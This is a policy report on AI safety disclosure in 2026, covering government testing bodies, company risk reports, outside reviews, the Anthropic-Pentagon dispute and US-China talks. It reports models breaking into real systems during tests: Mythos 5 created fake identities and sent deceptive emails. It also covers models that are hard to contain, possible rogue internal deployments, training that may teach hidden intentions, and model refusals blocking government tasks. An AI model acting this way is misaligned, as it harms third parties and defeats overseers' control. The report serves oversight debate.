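Outside checks help partly because developers overlook things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into real outside systems. It disclosed these in July. In August, staff gathering records to share with METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, noticed a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Preparing for the outside check was enough to reveal the missed case, without METR having to read anything.

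Publication can also give early warning. When Britain's AISI reported that Mythos Preview could complete an attack on a simulated company network, security staff at a hospital learned roughly what criminals might soon be able to do. Customers and lawmakers can press a company to fix a fault only if they know about it. Testers who share their methods also save each other work. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, so a university can run similar tests without building everything itself.

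Most of the danger in publishing safety test results comes from the details. A novice might learn from a full report on a biological test which steps the model helps with most. Published questions also tend to end up in training data, so a later model may pass a test because it was trained on the answers. A plain statement of what a model can do is much less useful to an attacker, though it may encourage rival developers by showing them that something is possible.

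### Why CAISI stopped publishing

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models (Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out that month's executive order on advanced AI (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI could still test models and share results within the government. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

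Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold a jailbreak or the details of a biological test, but a poor reason to stop all public reports. A struggle over who controls testing may explain more than fear of misuse does. The *Journal* described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was also in a weak position. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

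The pause was supposed to end once officials had carried out the order. They finished the review framework in August, but in November CAISI still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence.

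Some people who care about national security did not want the halt. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He pointed out that CAISI had publicly exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that American businesses could avoid them. On this view, the secrecy harmed the country's interests. The secrecy was also incomplete, since the results of CAISI and AISI's joint test of Kimi K3 still became public.

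The harm from the halt was obvious within days, when the government's order took Fable offline. CAISI had tested Fable's safeguards. A one-page public statement could have reported their strength without describing the jailbreak, and it would have shown whether the government's own testers supported the shutdown.

### The unpublished framework

The June order classified the hacking tests and the threshold at which a model counts as covered. Officials share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order did not classify the framework that sets out how the review works, and many people expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it. Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event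 to promote the framework, but the White House kept it private and gave Semafor no reason.

Some of the missing details have leaked. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", the two terms that determine which closed models it covers. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This timing is convenient for the companies, but problems found that late are expensive to fix, and the developer's own staff may already have been using the model for months.

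OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on a draft of the framework, while smaller companies mostly had to guess what was in it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that firms not invited to the August briefing knew nothing of its contents, and that it was unclear whether any allied government would get early access to models. Semafor heard concerns in the industry that uninvited firms may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds that some developers of open models fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Nothing suggests that the largest companies asked for secrecy, but the secrecy gives them an advantage over competitors who cannot read the rules.

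The complaints came from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies have read it. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to take over.

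The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government released 132 pages in September, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November, the national cyber director's office declined to hand over the key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy two months earlier (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

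Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, argues that a test's prompts and scoring rules should stay secret, because developers who knew them could train a model to get the result they wanted. But she says the government could publish a common testing method, approve independent testers to apply it, and put details of foreign threats in a classified annex. She thinks CAISI should run the public part, with the NSA contributing what it knows about threats.

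Publishing this information would be safer than the present arrangement. A foreign hacker gains almost nothing from reading how officials define "state-of-the-art", but a small developer needs to know. Publication would also let outsiders look for omissions. They cannot currently tell whether officials check only for hacking or also for models that deceive their developers or evade monitoring, which matter more for loss of control.

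### A government institute that does publish

Britain's AISI is also part of the government, tests many of the same models and works with the intelligence services, yet it publishes a good deal. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed a failure in its own testing, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's hacking safeguards were off. In nine of 43 attempts, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

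AISI counted 17 such actions by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nolan. They included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. Because AISI made its findings public rather than settling the matter privately with the two companies, other testers learned that they should restrict internet access. AISI also stopped leaving it on by default. In October it published a further investigation, which found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Anthropic released its own analysis at the same time and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

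AISI has an easier choice than the American agencies because it sits in a science ministry, its influence depends on its reputation, and most of the models it criticises come from American companies. It also holds things back. Its first published test results, in May 2024, identified the models by colours instead of names. AISI has relied on companies for voluntary access, so it has some reason not to embarrass them. Its record is still good evidence against the idea that a state must stop publishing once models become dangerous. It reported on Mythos and its successors without giving out working attacks, and nobody has shown that its reports helped an attacker.

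### What companies disclose

Most leading developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what safeguards they added. Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Each covers the company's models as of a certain date, including unreleased ones, and gives a reasoned estimate of how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried out the format that October in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* and judged the risk very low but not negligible.

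Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. It also admitted several lapses, which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had repeatedly graded the models' written reasoning during training, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. AI agents with access to sensitive resources had also worked without monitoring or restrictions. These admissions were bad publicity for a company that sells itself as careful, and they make the rest of the report more believable. But the published version omits some passages, and readers have to trust the company's judgment about which ones to leave out.

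METR has seen some material that is not available to the public. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because later tests, including its own, had shown that the model could not do the research.

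In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's argument about misalignment, which means models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their main reason for thinking the risk was low will no longer apply if capabilities keep improving.

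The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but couldn't check its facts against the company's records or test the models. The internal version contained examples that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, which allowed METR to publish a fairly harsh verdict.

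### What Anthropic redacted

For its next, much deeper study, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The speedup matters for loss of control because a company whose AI does more of its research has less time to notice problems between one model and the next.

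METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public got the conclusion without most of that evidence. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Withholding this information serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but it may also serve safety, because publishing a method that makes AI research faster would speed up all developers, including those who take fewer precautions.

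That defence works less well for a difference between the two versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. At that speed a company makes 23.6 months of its former progress in a year, compared with 24 months at double speed. Admitting the uncertainty would hardly have helped a competitor, but it would have told readers that Anthropic was close to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought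 they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion when the check ended. A competitor might want the figure, but so would anyone judging whether the company acts on its stated priorities.

METR depends on the companies it examines. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledged that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without the public finding out. If a fifth company had joined, found to have the worst problems of the five, and then left, readers would not have known. There is no evidence that this happened. When METR (2026) assessed Claude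 Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary for the system card, although METR approved the final text.

The terms for outside reviewers are improving. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and it gave up any veto over their analysis of the risks, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can still redact confidential evidence. The US government has accepted less outside scrutiny of its own reviews, whose rules outsiders cannot read.

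### Stronger models that stay inside the company

On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

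Anthropic is right about that. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the company's own staff may give it access to code, computing power and the training of its successor. METR concluded that internal agents at the four companies in its spring study could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments hard to shut down. The break-in at Hugging Face also involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

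Companies also publish the least about models they use only internally. They normally publish a system card when they release a model, so they have no obvious occasion to publish anything about a model they never release. Both commercial and national-security interests favour this secrecy. A company can use its best model to speed up its research without telling competitors what is possible, and an intelligence agency may prefer that foreign governments don't find out either.

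### What the disclosure laws changed

Until 2026, American developers published safety information mainly because they had promised to. In 2023 the leading developers told the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. They kept the promise unevenly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish even a short model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its model card until the following month.

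California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice have since made part of this a duty. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce risk |
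| What only officials get | Incident reports, usually within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours | The full framework and a full report on each model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 partly fills the gap for internal models, but the summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and the White House has not done the same for its framework.

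So far, the law has been useful mainly for letting outsiders check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this and said the wording was ambiguous. Whoever was right, the accusation was possible only because the framework was public.

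Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. OpenAI asked the state's governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Industry groups opposed the bill, and before it passed, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. In New York, the governor's changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta refused to sign the EU code, saying it went beyond the AI Act.

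In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei claims that Anthropic wanted a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. He was answering Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored the bill, so Calvin was well placed to contradict him. Calvin reasonably objected that Anthropic had complied with the law by writing a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. Because the law lets each developer write its own promises and allows fines for breaking them, developers have a reason to promise less. An Anthropic draft of a federal bill, leaked in October, would also have overridden many state laws.

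The laws have probably done more to make reluctant companies publish something than to make the more open ones publish more. Anthropic was already publishing long system cards before 2026, and no law required it to let METR study its research. The public would know less about Model 2 if Anthropic had disclosed only what the law required.

### The case against building advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argued against developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, without telling the public. His argument runs roughly as follows:

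1. A company may well build AGI before 2030.
2. By default it will keep the system secret for months while using it to automate research and build something stronger.
3. During that time perhaps a few dozen people will work on whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.
4. So small a group, working in a hurry and under competitive pressure, is likely to miss or dismiss a serious problem, and humans could lose control.
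5. Even if the system obeys, the few people who control it will have enormous power that nobody else can check.
6. Developers should therefore tell the public what their best systems can do and let many more outside scientists examine the evidence that they are safe.

The first premise was a forecast, and events in 2026 have made it look more plausible. The second has partly come true. Companies use much stronger models internally, but employees talk to reporters, so outsiders know that the models exist but not much about them. The fourth premise matters most to anyone worried about losing control of AI. Anthropic's overlooked fourth incident supports it, because staff who were searching for such cases still missed one. Larger groups miss things too, but outsiders have less reason to explain a warning away.

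Someone who puts national security first would reply that openness makes the race worse. If an American company announced that it had AGI, China's government would probably spend more, and its spies would try harder to steal the weights. Scientists could also leak methods. On this view, officials with security clearances can provide the outside check without a public announcement.

Theft is a serious worry, but mostly for weights and methods, which Kokotajlo's argument does not require anyone to publish. In 2024 he and Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed that companies disclose their systems' capabilities, the goals and values they are trying to train into them, and their arguments that the systems are safe. Foreign spies may learn much of this anyway. The danger that an announcement would speed up a rival is harder to dismiss, particularly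 if the rival does not yet know that AGI is possible, although a rival only about 90 days behind will find that out soon.

Review by cleared officials is a weaker check than public scrutiny. It lets more people see the evidence, but a government that wants the model for its own operations may share the company's wish to proceed. The officials would be a better check if some came from outside the security agencies and could publish a disagreement without revealing the methods. CAISI could have done this job before June 2026, and AISI still does it for the models it is allowed to test.

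## Limits on military use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government both reviews and buys AI models. In a dispute over military use in early 2026, Anthropic, rather than the government, wanted restrictions. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk".

### The terms in dispute

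American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

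Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two bans. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. If officers had broken the terms, the company would probably never have known.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and offered to help the Pentagon research improvements to such systems. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can already buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model can combine millions of such records into a picture of each person's life.

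The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use and objected to a supplier setting the limits. But "lawful" is a looser limit than it sounds, because no American law bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but a Defense Secretary can rewrite it.

Talks broke down within weeks:

- On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.
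- On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, which would have given the state control of the product without owning the firm.
- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any business with the company.
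- On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and on 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her.

### What OpenAI and others signed

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that other model developers accepted the Pentagon's standard. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted it by late February, and OpenAI announced its own deal hours after Hegseth's post.

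The parts of its Pentagon contract that OpenAI published let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It said the contract held the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if officials later loosened them.

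Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff, just after OpenAI, a competitor, had won over his customer. OpenAI's weapons clause does add little to the government's existing rules. But OpenAI said that it would run its models only on cloud servers, keep control of its own filters and involve staff with security clearances. If so, it has more practical control than Anthropic had. It could also interrupt a military operation more easily, which the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic would do.

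### Two designations and two rulings

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts and from the work contractors do for the department. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that officials more typically apply it to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments. Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to challenge the label twice.

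| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law covers | National-security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

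Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused the law. The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, and relied on its loss of trust in the company. Michael had partly blamed that loss on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

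Lin also thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. In the same meeting, Hegseth had threatened both to apply the label and to treat Claude as essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Agencies including the NSA later began using Anthropic's Mythos model.

The government's best answer was that a supplier with strong moral views might train its next model to refuse certain military tasks, whatever the contract said, and that testers might miss the change. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found a similar worry reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. He also wrote that there had been a dispute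 over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority feared that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail.

Lin had looked at similar incidents and found less danger in them. The refusals she examined happened at a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before it imposed the label that the company had no objection. Lin's account of how much danger Anthropic posed is more convincing than the majority's, but the majority is right that a commander needs to know in advance what a model will refuse to do.

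The courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive from much the same timeline. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and that Hegseth acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, and that nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Both may be partly right, because they were judging different measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not why the president told agencies with no military role to do the same, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

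Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech claim. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice. Under the law's definition, the risk is that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Read together, those words suggest hidden and hostile acts, whereas Anthropic stated its limits openly in a contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

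On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). The case was still open in November, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain even though Lin had struck down the government-wide ban.

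### Was Anthropic acting on principle?

Anthropic knew beforehand that refusing might be expensive. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, less than 1% of the company's revenue at the rate it announced that February. The label put far more revenue at risk, because many large companies do some work for the military. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It had a reason to estimate high, since it was trying to prove harm, but more than 100 business customers did contact it in alarm.

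A company interested only in sales would probably have signed, as its competitors did. Anthropic had also kept the two bans for two years without public attention, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The refusal had commercial benefits too. The day after Hegseth's announcement, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that its stand appealed to the engineers AI companies compete to hire. If Anthropic had signed, it might have lost some of its own staff, many of whom joined because of its reputation for caution. If Claude had then killed civilians by mistake, that could have done lasting damage to the company's reputation.

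But Amodei could not have counted on these benefits on 26 February, when he faced a specific threat from the head of the world's largest military. Principle explains the refusal better than profit does, though that doesn't mean Anthropic was right about weapons. The principle was also limited, since Anthropic had already agreed to a wide range of military work, including offensive hacking.

### The case for private limits

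Anthropic's reliability argument is strong for today's language models. Suppose a weapon searches an area with 100 military vehicles and 9,900 civilian ones. If it recognises 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes only 2% of the civilian ones for targets, it would attack 95 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones. A person who checks each target could catch many of these errors, though a tired or hurried person may approve whatever the weapon selects.

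Autonomous weapons aren't always reckless. For decades, warships have had guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because people react too slowly. Those guns do one narrow job in conditions that engineers can test thoroughly. Choosing targets in a city with a general-purpose model is far harder, and if thousands of weapons run the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once.

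The other argument for limits is that AI could let a government oppress a population without many people's cooperation. Governments have always needed that cooperation, and some of those people refuse or leak information. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. At that ratio the United States would need nearly two million. If a million tokens cost $1, an AI model could read 2,000 tokens a day about each of 260 million American adults for roughly $190 million a year. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might disobey an order to fire on a crowd.

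### The case against them

Democracies put elected leaders in charge of the military so that nobody else can decide when it fights. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Elon Musk exercised a veto of this kind in 2022, when he turned down a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Another company might refuse to help defend Taiwan because it earns money in China.

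Emergencies make a company's veto over military uses more dangerous. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to a ban. If he described the offer accurately, it was a poor one, because a commander under missile attack has no time to phone a supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the administration, but his argument doesn't depend on that connection.

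These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but they don't justify threatening a company's unrelated business. A company's refusal also isn't much of a veto when there are other sellers, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many. It would become a veto if a single company had by far the best model.

The democratic argument also applies to the Pentagon. Congress represents voters too, and it could limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance by law. Such limits would bind every supplier, and a new Defense Secretary could not remove them, so they would be safer than relying on Anthropic's contracts or Hegseth's directives.

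### How much of this concerns catastrophe?

Mass surveillance is mainly a civil liberties issue, and it would be wrong even if it never led to a disaster. It becomes a catastrophic risk if it helps a small group seize power, as the Forethought researchers feared AI might, and then makes that group impossible to remove by preventing opponents from organising in secret.

When an autonomous weapon fires at the wrong target, the harm is terrible but usually local. In a crisis between nuclear powers, however, one mistaken attack might start a war before anyone could explain it. Offensive hacking, which Anthropic's terms allowed, seems just as likely to cause such a crisis, for instance if a model damaged a rival's power grid or warning systems.

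The two bans probably did little to reduce these risks. They covered one supplier, which had no way to enforce them, and the Pentagon could turn to competitors with looser terms. They would have helped mainly by giving an officer or official who saw a violation a clear rule to cite.

The punishment may matter more. In a brief that Lin quotes, 38 employees of AI companies warned that it would discourage debate among the people who best understand how the technology could fail catastrophically. The D.C. Circuit's majority would still protect a company that criticises a military use in public, but if the ruling stands, a company that refuses to supply its model for that use risks exclusion from all Pentagon work. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision leaves contractors unsure what else could count as a supply chain risk. CCIA,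 a trade association, backed Anthropic in court and wants fewer risks for its members, but the uncertainty is real. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model already in military use now has more to lose by withdrawing it.

The government's own argument in court, that Claude is unpredictable, also supports more caution, because any company's model is a poor choice for selecting targets if it is unpredictable. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Mythos 5's attacks on real targets during a British test that summer gave the judges more reason to worry. But the Pentagon has conceded that Claude is no more opaque than the models it is buying instead.

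## Talks between rival countries about AI risk

Anthropic's contract terms limited only what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and even an act of Congress would not bind China's army. Limits that apply in both countries require an agreement between their governments. Some American AI companies have called for one more openly than their own government has, while others mainly want to sell to China.

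### What talks could do

Suppose a model escapes from an American company's test environment and breaks into a power company in Guangdong. Chinese investigators trace the attack to servers in Virginia, but they can't tell whether it was an accident or the start of an American attack. If the two countries are in a standoff over Taiwan, a wrong guess could start a war. Retaliation would be less likely if an American official could call Beijing within the hour, explain the accident and list the addresses to block. Similar accidents have happened. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a British test.

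Rivals can also agree on limits and set up ways to check compliance. A limit without checks is still useful if each side would want to keep it anyway, but much less so if cheating brings an advantage, as it would with a cap on the size of models anyone may train.

Security agencies have reasons to be wary of these talks. A warning about the accident in Guangdong would reveal to China that an American laboratory has a model capable of the break-in, and perhaps how officials noticed it. A rival could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. But in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn as much about the United States.

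Companies' interests depend on what they sell. Nvidia wants Chinese customers, so it gains from almost any improvement in relations. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they have little revenue there to protect. They would gain from predictable rules, especially if the rules also applied to the Chinese developers who undercut their prices. A joint slowdown would slow their growth, but it might also preserve their lead.

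### From Geneva to Paris

In November 2023 the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In May 2024 the two governments held their first official talks devoted to AI, in Geneva. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

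Biden and Xi agreed on one limit when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't verify compliance, because inspectors would have to examine each country's most secret systems. But neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so neither has much reason to cheat. Officers in either country can also cite the statement when arguing against automating part of the launch process.

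In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted more attention to security risks and called the summit a missed opportunity. The refusals did little direct harm, because the declaration hardly dealt with catastrophic risk. But they showed that the American government no longer wanted to lead the international effort on AI safety.

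Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation body in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 countries and no major Western democracy, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China promotes it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". That concern is reasonable for a country that can't train its own frontier models, but it is mainly about access. An organisation without the United States also can't limit what most of the leading developers build.

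### What Trump and Xi agreed

| Date | Place | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Busan | A trade truce, but no AI agreement |
| May 2026 | Beijing | A plan to start an official dialogue |
| September 2026 | Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
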